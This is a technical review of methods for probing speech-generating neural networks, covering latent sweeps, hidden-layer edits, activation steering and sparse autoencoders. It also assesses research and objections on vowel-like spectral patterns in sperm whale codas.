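### From the model to the whale

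Beguš and colleagues claim causation only inside the model, but they also draw an inference about whales. The code can represent only a few properties, and the generator has to produce convincing codas from which the Q-network can recover the bits. The properties it assigns to the bits are therefore likely to be important features of codas, and perhaps meaningful ones. These properties include the number and timing of clicks, which biologists already considered important, and Beguš and colleagues argue that this lends credibility to the two frequency properties.

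A network's use of a property is some evidence that the property means something to whales, but training rewards properties that are easy to recover, whether or not they are meaningful. The network could use differences in body size, diving depth or recording conditions as a code if they leave a clear trace in the sound. A network trained on human speech could likewise use a bit to encode a deep voice.

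The method also needs people to propose which properties to measure. Whatever the property, one of the five bits will have the largest effect on it, so finding a leading bit is not in itself evidence that the property matters. A useful control would be the same analysis of something whales almost certainly don't use, such as the level of background hiss. If one bit dominated there too, the results for frequency would be much less interesting.

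The method also does not work for properties that a program cannot measure reliably in noisy sound. Beguš and colleagues list this among its main limits.

### Vowel-like patterns in real codas

Even so, the frequency results prompted the team to look for frequency patterns in real recordings after they released an early version of the whale study in 2023. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) studied 1,375 codas from tags attached to the calling whales. They cut out the silence between clicks to make any frequency pattern easier to see.

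They found two kinds of coda, which they named a-codas and i-codas by analogy with the vowels [a], whose formants are close together, and [i], whose formants are far apart. An a-coda has a single formant below 10 kHz, at about 5,800 Hz on average, and an i-coda has two, at about 3,800 and 6,600 Hz. Both kinds occur with the same click timing, and a whale can switch from one to the other between consecutive codas.

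A program assigned every click to the same kind in 78% of the codas. If about 35% of clicks were of the i kind and each click were independent, only about 12% of five-click codas would be uniform. This difference rules out random variation from click to click. It is weaker evidence that whales control the pattern, because clicks made within a second or two also share the whale's depth and position.

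Depth is a serious concern because it correlated with the frequency of the spectral peak at r = 0.59, so it could account for about a third of the variation. Beguš and colleagues reply that both kinds of coda occur at various depths. They also found codas whose frequency rises or falls from click to click, which they compare to diphthongs (vowels that change in quality, as in "ride"). One whale produced a falling coda and then a rising one during a single dive, whereas a simple effect of depth should have changed the frequency in the same direction in both.

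Beguš and colleagues overstate the match in their 2026 paper when they say that the two patterns correspond one-to-one to the properties their network encoded, with a-codas and i-codas corresponding to mean frequency and diphthongs to the regularity of frequency. The network's results gave the team a reason to examine frequency, but they did not predict two separate kinds of coda, which the team found by inspecting recordings. Counting formants in the generated codas could test the link directly, by showing whether bit 0 switches them between one formant and two.

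Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026), in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, then asked whether the two kinds of coda behave like vowels in other respects. A poster on the work, *The phonology of sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) coda vowels*, gives the main numbers:

- The 1+1+3 codas divide about evenly between a and i, but i is rarer in several other types.
- Among 1+1+3 codas, a-codas last longer on average. In at least three of the four whales studied, i-codas come in a short and a long form.
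- Whales differ in their usual speed. The typical a-coda lasts 1.11 seconds for one whale and 1.28 for another.
- The first click is more likely to differ from the rest when the whale has just switched between a and i. The odds are about 3.7 times as high.

According to National Geographic's *We’re one step closer to understanding the sperm whale ‘alphabet’*, the team argues that such patterns wouldn't appear if the vowels were random by-products of clicking. But by-products that aren't random could also produce these patterns. If whales prefer certain coda types when they are deep underwater or excited, and depth or excitement also changes how the clicks sound, coda type and "vowel" will be correlated even if the whales don't control the vowel.

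### Objections from other researchers

Luke Rendell, a marine biologist at the University of St Andrews, called the comparison with vowels "completely nonsense" in Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*. He said there was no evidence that whales respond to the difference, and suspected a recording artefact. Each click is several pulses in quick succession, and overlapping copies of a sound can create ripples in its spectrum that look like formants.

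The spacing of the ripples allows a rough check. Two copies of a sound separated by a delay d reinforce each other at frequencies 1/d apart. The second pulse arrives about 3.1 milliseconds after the first, so the ripples would be only about 320 Hz apart, while the two formants of an i-coda are about 2,800 Hz apart. For the click-by-click analysis, Beguš and colleagues also used a window that ends before the second pulse, so the later pulses are unlikely to explain that result.

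An echo about 0.35 milliseconds after the direct sound would produce the right spacing. In water, that delay corresponds to a detour of about half a metre, so a reflection within the whale's head could be responsible. Two tags, one on the caller and one on another whale, recorded the same 17 codas, and the spectra matched almost fully. This is evidence against an echo at the tag, but an echo inside the caller's head would reach both tags.

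The forum post *how articulate are the whales* argues for such an echo. Its author reanalysed the published data with many other settings for the peak finder, expecting the pattern to disappear. With more than half of these settings, at least 90% of the peak counts stayed the same, so the pattern doesn't depend on a lucky choice of settings. The author accepts that the pattern is real but argues that whales can't control it, because no known muscle could reshape the sound within a 5-millisecond click.

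Commenters on the post point out that the whale would only have to change the shape of its air sacs between sounds. That reply is convincing for codas in which all the clicks match. It also fits the finding about first clicks, since a whale still adjusting its air sacs when a coda begins would produce an odd first click. An echo does not rule out deliberate control, because the whale might control the reflecting surface.

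Whether the difference means anything to whales is a separate question. Stephanie King, a marine biologist at the University of Bristol, told Science News that the pattern might reflect arousal, as similar patterns do in many animals. Shane Gero, a co-author of the whale studies, agreed that it might encode an emotional state. *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* (Bassi, August 2026) reported that whales near ships shortened the intervals between clicks and used one click pattern more than another. Arousal could explain these changes as easily as communication could.

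Other outside researchers are more favourable. Denise Herzing of Florida Atlantic University objects to the word "vowel" but considers the pattern "well worth exploring". Mason Youngblood of Stony Brook University told Scientific American, in *Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language*, that the sounds can convey more information than researchers previously thought. A choice between two kinds of coda adds at most one bit of information per coda. It is unknown whether whales use that bit, as Beguš says in the same article.

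Beguš also told Science News in November 2025 that his team had found the pattern in other laboratories' recordings, made with different equipment, but had not yet published the work. Independent recordings would help show whether the pattern is an artefact. To test whether the number of formants matters to whales, researchers could play them codas with identical timing but either one formant or two, and compare their replies. Filtered recordings of real codas would be better for this than the generator's noisy output.

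## Testing hidden layers and other speech synthesisers

In an input sweep, researchers measure only the finished sound. They can also measure a generator's hidden layers as a latent value changes, or keep the latent values fixed and change a hidden layer directly. Many current speech synthesisers have no small set of latent values to sweep, so researchers have little choice but to change hidden layers directly.

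### Following [s] through the layers

Beguš and Zhou traced z₁₁, the variable from the "spit" and "pit" network, through WaveGAN's four intermediate convolutional layers. Each layer holds many time series side by side, called feature maps. The first layer has 512 of them with 64 values each, and the fourth has 64 with 4,096 values each. After the network had replaced negative values with zero, Beguš and Zhou averaged the N maps at every time step:

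$$A(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i(t)$$

This gives one curve per layer. Each curve covers the same 1.024 seconds as the final sound, so a phonetician can line it up with the waveform.

They then lowered z₁₁ from 5 to -15 in steps of 2 while holding the other 99 variables fixed. In the first layer, four of the 64 averaged values grew into spikes as z₁₁ fell. In the second, the spikes became a more detailed outline of the hiss, and in the third, the hiss was easier to tell apart from the vowel. In the fourth layer, the hiss, the silence of the stop and the vowel were visible and lined up almost exactly with the final waveform.

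An input sweep can't show these intermediate stages. Every effect of z₁₁ has to pass through the first layer, so the change in that layer as a whole certainly produces the [s]. It is less certain that the four spikes produce it, because maps that change in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. To test this, one could reset just those four time steps to their values at z₁₁ = 5, run the remaining layers, and check whether the [s] disappears. The usual caution about extreme values also applies, since only two of the 11 settings (-1 and 1) lie in the training range.

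Beguš and Zhou also measured loudness and pitch in the averaged curves of their reduplication network and correlated them with the same measurements in 30 final outputs.

| Layer | Highest frequency the curve can show | Correlation for loudness | Correlation for pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31 Hz | 0.44 | -0.02 |
| Second | 125 Hz | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Third | 500 Hz | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 2,000 Hz | 0.82 | 0.55 |

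The table shows where pitch becomes visible as a vibration. A curve needs at least two values per cycle to show a vibration, and the first two layers have too few for most voices. Every layer must still encode pitch in some form, because the latent values already determine it. The table therefore does not show that the network determines loudness before pitch.

### Editing the first layer

The fully connected layer comes before the convolutional layers and outputs a grid of 1,024 channels by 16 time steps. Each latent variable has its own grid of weights of the same size. The layer multiplies each grid by its variable's value, then adds the results to a fixed grid B.

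In *Exploring the encoding of linguistic representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, Bruno Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš used these grids to compare variables without labelling any outputs. They trained a ciwGAN on nine words from TIMIT and averaged the absolute weights in each grid. The nine code variables had larger weights than the 91 noise variables, as one would expect, because training rewards the generator for making the code recoverable.

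This is a quick way to find influential variables, though it doesn't show what they influence. The comparison is also slightly unequal because a noise variable has a standard deviation of about 0.58, while one entry of a nine-way code has only about 0.31. A code variable therefore needs weights nearly twice as large to cause the same typical variation.

Šegedin and Beguš next fed each grid by itself into the convolutional layers. Each code variable's grid produced a different one of the nine words, while the grids of the nine noise variables with the largest weights produced nothing recognisable. A researcher could get nearly the same result from the input by setting one code variable to 1 and all the noise to zero, because the two methods differ only in the fixed grid B.

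Editing a single column of a grid, which covers 64 milliseconds, makes a change that practically no input setting can make. The latent values can only scale 100 fixed grids, so changing one column through them almost always changes some of the other 15. For each of the 12 vowels in the nine words, Šegedin and Beguš found a column that produced the vowel by itself. Columns for similar vowels tended to resemble each other even when they came from different words. For example, the column for an [i] in "greasy" correlated positively with the one for "beer" and negatively with the one for "water". The training objective doesn't require this reuse, and a sweep from one word to another wouldn't have revealed it.

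One copy of the vowel column from "suit" produced only a vowel, but three copies in a row unexpectedly produced an [s] followed by a vowel. The same happened with the column for the last vowel of "greasy", and all eight ways of filling three places with these two columns gave an [s] followed by a vowel. When 64 channels were switched on at a time, some groups produced only hiss and others only a vowel.

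Šegedin and Beguš suggest that the columns carry information about the neighbouring [s] as well as the vowel. This is plausible, since both vowels follow an [s] in their words. But the convolutional layers might turn any three identical columns into a hiss and a vowel. Repeating the test with a vowel from "water" or "like" would distinguish between these explanations.

### Sounds outside their words

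*A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs* (Šegedin, 2025) describes a further limit of input sweeps. Each weight grid ties sounds to particular moments, so sweeps keep producing the word shapes that the network learned. They can't easily show whether the network has learned rules about which sounds may stand next to each other in any word. To test for these rules, Šegedin replaces the fully connected layer's output with random numbers. The convolutional layers treat every moment alike, so any pattern in the resulting sounds should come from such local rules.

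In an ordinary ciwGAN, the random grids produced almost nothing that resembled speech. Šegedin therefore trained generators with 8 channels instead of 1,024, and these produced varied sequences of recognisable speech sounds.

The size of the grid helps to explain the difference. The 100 latent values can change the grid in at most 100 independent directions. A full-size grid has 16,384 numbers, so only about 0.6% of the variation in a random grid lies in directions that the later layers were trained on. With 8 channels, the grid has 128 numbers and the share rises to about 78%.

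To test for a learned rule, he used two sets of six synthetic words. In the first set ("scope", "gasp", "expect", "sticks", "whisky" and "past"), no vowel directly follows [s]. In the second, "bossy", "sap" and "six" replace the last three words. He generated 200 outputs for each condition and measured the time from the end of the [s] to the start of voicing in the vowel.

With the fully connected layer in place, this gap was 21 milliseconds longer in the network trained on the first set. With random grids, it was about 13 milliseconds longer. The pattern survives without the fully connected layer, but the data are also consistent with the bypass removing half of it. The drop from 21 to 13 milliseconds was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), which is too little evidence for Šegedin's conclusion that the two kinds of output are "equally biased" by the training words. Only one narrow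 network was trained per word set, so random differences between training runs may also account for part of the effect.

Researchers can't use this method on an existing network because they have to decide on the narrow layer before training.

### Starting from a real recording

A variational autoencoder allows a sweep to start from a real recording. In *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled and Interpretable Representations from Sequential Data*, Hsu, Zhang and Glass (2017) built one with two groups of latent variables, one for a 200-millisecond segment of speech and one for what stays roughly constant over a whole utterance, such as the voice. They encoded five segments from TIMIT and moved one variable at a time from -3 to 3. One segment variable moved the vowel from the back of the mouth to the front, and another turned a vowel into a fricative (a hissing consonant such as [s]). The utterance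 variables mainly changed pitch and volume and left the pattern of formants almost intact.

*Learning Latent Representations for Style Control and Transfer in End-to-End Speech Synthesis* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2018) adds 32 latent variables to Tacotron 2, a system that reads text aloud. The model was trained on 105 hours of audiobooks by one speaker. Moving dimension 6 between -0.9 and 0.7 changed the overall pitch, raising dimension 10 from 0.1 to 0.9 exaggerated the pitch's local rises and falls, and another dimension controlled speaking rate. The reported values are all typical of a normally distributed variable, so this evidence doesn't depend on extremes. Because the text is a separate input, changing a latent variable is also much less likely to turn one word into another.

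Both papers show example spectrograms from their sweeps but report no side-effect scores. A few spectrograms can't establish Zhang and colleagues' claim that only one attribute changes at a time.

In an earlier paper, *Learning Latent Representations for Speech Generation and Transformation*, Hsu, Zhang and Glass (2017) give numbers for both. They averaged the latent codes of many examples of each sound and took the difference between two sounds' averages. They added the difference between the vowels of "father" and "cat" to the codes of ten recorded segments, then used separate classifiers to identify the vowel and the speaker. In a second test they changed the speaker instead.

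| Edit | Probability of the new value | Probability of what should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Father" vowel to "cat" vowel | 0.5% to 29.7% | Original speaker: 50.8% to 41.7% |
| Female speaker to male speaker | 0.02% to 28.7% | Original sound: 54.6% to 48.7% |

The classifier gave the new vowel a probability of 29.7% after the edit, compared with 34.1% for the original vowel before it, so the new vowel was almost as recognisable as the old one. The side effects are harder to judge because encoding and decoding a recording can blur it even without an edit. The proper baseline is therefore an unedited recording that has been encoded and decoded.

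### Encoding the output again

An encoder can also help to detect side effects. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, change one latent variable, decode the result, and encode the output again to see which variables have moved. Let h(z) be the code that comes back after decoding and re-encoding z, and let z′ be the same code with a new random value for variable j. The response of variable k is

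$$M_{jk} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,E\left[(h_k(z') - h_k(z))^2\right]}$$

The formula contains a half because the mean squared difference between two independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2. M for j and j is 1 if the encoder recovers the change in variable j perfectly, and 0 if it detects no effect. Any response in another variable is a sign that the two are linked. For instance, if a model stores an angle in two variables, changing either one affects both.

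This method is attractive for speech because it needs neither a listener nor an [s] detector. But it measures side effects on other latent variables, while a phonetician cares about side effects on the sound. If one variable controlled both [s] and pitch, re-encoding could return a change in that variable alone, and the table of responses would show no side effects. A second version by Leeb and colleagues uses known labels to show which real properties each variable affects, and a causal disentanglement score summarises the results.

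The encoder can also make mistakes. If an edit produces a sound unlike anything in the training data, the encoder may assign it the code of a more familiar sound, and several variables will appear to change in response.

In a fiwGAN, the Q-network could serve as the encoder for the code bits, but a clean result would be nearly guaranteed because training already rewards it.

### Directions in a space of voices

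In *VoxGenesis*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) searched for directions in a GAN that receives the content of an utterance separately from the voice. A sequence of tokens determines what is said, and a normally distributed vector z determines who says it. A small network M first transforms z. As Härkönen and colleagues did with images, Lin and colleagues found the principal components of M's output, which are the directions in which it varies most. They then moved voices along these directions. Applying the method to z itself would have been pointless, because z varies equally in every direction.

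The first component changed how male or female the voice sounded, the third changed pitch, and later ones changed subtler qualities such as emotion. When Lin and colleagues shifted a male voice by -0.1 to -0.25 along the first component, a gender classifier's predictions became uncertain, and the voice's similarity to the original speaker fell from 0.9 to 0.7.

Their listening test is worth copying. Listeners heard edited samples and chose what had changed from ten options, four real and six decoys, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. They usually identified the change when the model had invented the voice, but less often when the voice came from a real recording, especially for tone and emotion. A direction that works on a model's own samples therefore needs a separate test on real speech.

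### Models without a short code

Many current speech systems compress sound into tokens, which are entries in a fixed codebook, and train a language model to predict them in order. CosyVoice3, for example, uses 25 tokens a second, so four seconds of speech becomes 100 tokens. Other systems use several tokens for each time step. *A Unifying Perspective on Audio Generative Modeling* (Yang, 2026) describes such a representation as having two axes, time and codebook depth, but neither axis is a control for pitch or speed.

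Diffusion and flow-matching models have a similar problem. They start from random noise, usually the same size as the representation they produce, and refine it in steps. The noise is an input, but a single noise value usually belongs to one small part of the output and has no obvious link to a property of the whole sentence.

Token models also make it harder to hold everything else fixed. They usually sample each token from the predicted probabilities, and every choice affects the later ones. Reusing the same random numbers helps only until the first token differs. Researchers therefore rely more on average effects over many voices and texts, as in experiments on people.

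Some systems still have a compact vector for voice or style, which researchers can sweep as Lin and colleagues did. In systems without one, researchers change the activations inside the network while it generates speech.

### Slowing speech down

Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues did this in three text-to-speech models in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026). They took 500 recorded utterances, made a slow and a fast version of each with software that preserves pitch, and ran all three versions through the models. The difference between the average activations for fast and slow speech is a direction, v, and Δ is half the distance between those two averages. An activation's position along v, written s(h), is measured from the average for normal speech.

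They then compared two ways of using the direction at each new token:

$$\text{adding:}\quad h \leftarrow h + k\Delta v$$

$$\text{clamping:}\quad h \leftarrow h + (k\Delta - s(h))\,v$$

Adding shifts the activation by the same amount every time, while clamping shifts it only as far as a target value. In one model Δ was 1.85, so k = -2 gives -3.7, which is the size of the shift when adding and the target when clamping. If the activation is already at -3, adding moves it to -6.7 and clamping moves it to -3.7. This difference matters because the model uses its earlier output to generate each token, so repeated shifts can accumulate.

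The table gives the results for k = -2. Qwen3-TTS read one 17-word sentence in 50 cloned voices, and the other two models each read it in 20. Automatic tools scored naturalness from 1 to 5 and compared each voice with the original.

| Model | Method | Words per second | Word errors | Naturalness | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | None | 3.54 | 6.6% | 3.39 | 0.71 |
| | Adding | 0.56 | 86.1% | 1.98 | 0.10 |
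| | Clamping | 2.14 | 8.6% | 2.76 | 0.52 |
| MOSS-TTS | None | 3.48 | 13.5% | 3.12 | 0.84 |
| | Adding | 0.67 | 40.6% | 2.13 | 0.53 |
| | Clamping | 2.05 | 9.1% | 2.93 | 0.79 |
| CosyVoice2 | None | 3.44 | 7.3% | 3.52 | 0.81 |
| | Adding | 2.13 | 55.3% | 2.98 | 0.73 |
| | Clamping | 2.46 | 16.2% | 3.26 | 0.81 |

With adding, 92% of the Qwen3-TTS outputs ran on until they hit the length limit, so the rate of 0.56 words per second reflects broken speech rather than slow speech. Clamping slowed the models by 28% to 41%, and none of its outputs ran on. Measuring only the speaking rate would miss this failure and make adding look better on all three models.

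Clamping preserved the speaker's identity in CosyVoice2 and almost entirely in MOSS-TTS, but in Qwen3-TTS the speaker similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.52, so Verdini and colleagues' description of identity as intact doesn't hold for that model. CosyVoice2 kept the voice but made more than twice as many word errors. At more moderate speeds, the better method depended on the model.

The direction might partly represent artefacts of the stretching software. A second direction, built from natural fast and slow speech to check this, changed the rate in the same way, though more weakly.

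They also tested where in the network the direction works. A probe distinguished fast from slow speech almost perfectly at nearly every depth, but clamping a single layer changed the speech rate substantially only around the middle layers. Someone choosing a layer by the probe's accuracy could easily have picked one where the intervention has little or no effect.

### Changing learned features

The direction for speaking rate came from labelled examples, but a sparse autoencoder finds candidate directions without labels. It is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on CosyVoice3's activations, each with 16,384 features, 50 of them active per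 token.

To find out what a feature stands for, they gave a language model the one-second clips that most activated the feature and asked for a description. Then they changed the feature during generation and measured the resulting speech. They report averages over 40 voices and 10 texts.

| Feature | Measurement | Unchanged | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter | Probability of laughter | 0.015 | 0.791 |
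| Speaker's gender | Probability that the voice is male | 0.629 | 0.944 or 0.063 |
| Speech rate | Duration of voiced sound | 3.96 s | 10.57 s or 2.75 s |

For the last two features, the two changed values come from opposite settings. These effects are large, and they are better evidence of what the features do than the written descriptions are. In a separate test on descriptions of audio features, the language model separated matching clips from others with a score of 0.653, where 0.5 is chance.

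There is much less evidence on side effects. Koriagin and colleagues write that changing the speech rate preserves the spoken content, but they report no word error rate in their main results. One is needed because speech that runs on or breaks down can also be measured as slow, as the additive outputs from Qwen3-TTS show. The settings were also extreme, at 50 or 60 times a feature's activation scale.

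The choice of baseline also matters, because the method replaces the original activation with the sparse autoencoder's imperfect copy. In the steered layer, the copy captured about 82% of the variation. A fair baseline would pass the activations through the autoencoder without changing any feature, so that copying errors affect both sides of the comparison.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) examines side effects a little more closely by comparing neutral and altered speech with the same text and speaker. It reports that altering one selected feature changed pitch and intensity but did not broadly change timing. The average frequency of the sound also rose or fell with the strength of the intervention.

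### Moving between two internal states

A researcher can also sweep between two activations that the network has actually produced. Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, studied a network that turns one person's brain recordings into speech. The person spoke sentences aloud, mouthed them silently and imagined saying them. For the same sentence in two of these modes, A and B, Maghsoudi and Mishra mixed the activations of one layer:

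$$h(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,h_A + \alpha\,h_B$$

They kept the brain recording from mode A as the input and moved α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Both ends of this sweep are ordinary states of the network, so it avoids extreme values, but the mixtures between them may still be unusual.

Maghsoudi and Mishra report that activations from spoken sentences restore the quality of decoding for imagined ones. When α is 1, this result is guaranteed, because the network's later layers receive only the spoken sentence's activations and therefore produce the spoken sentence's output. Replacing part of a layer is more informative. When they replaced the most influential groups of channels, decoding improved more than when they replaced the same number of groups at random.
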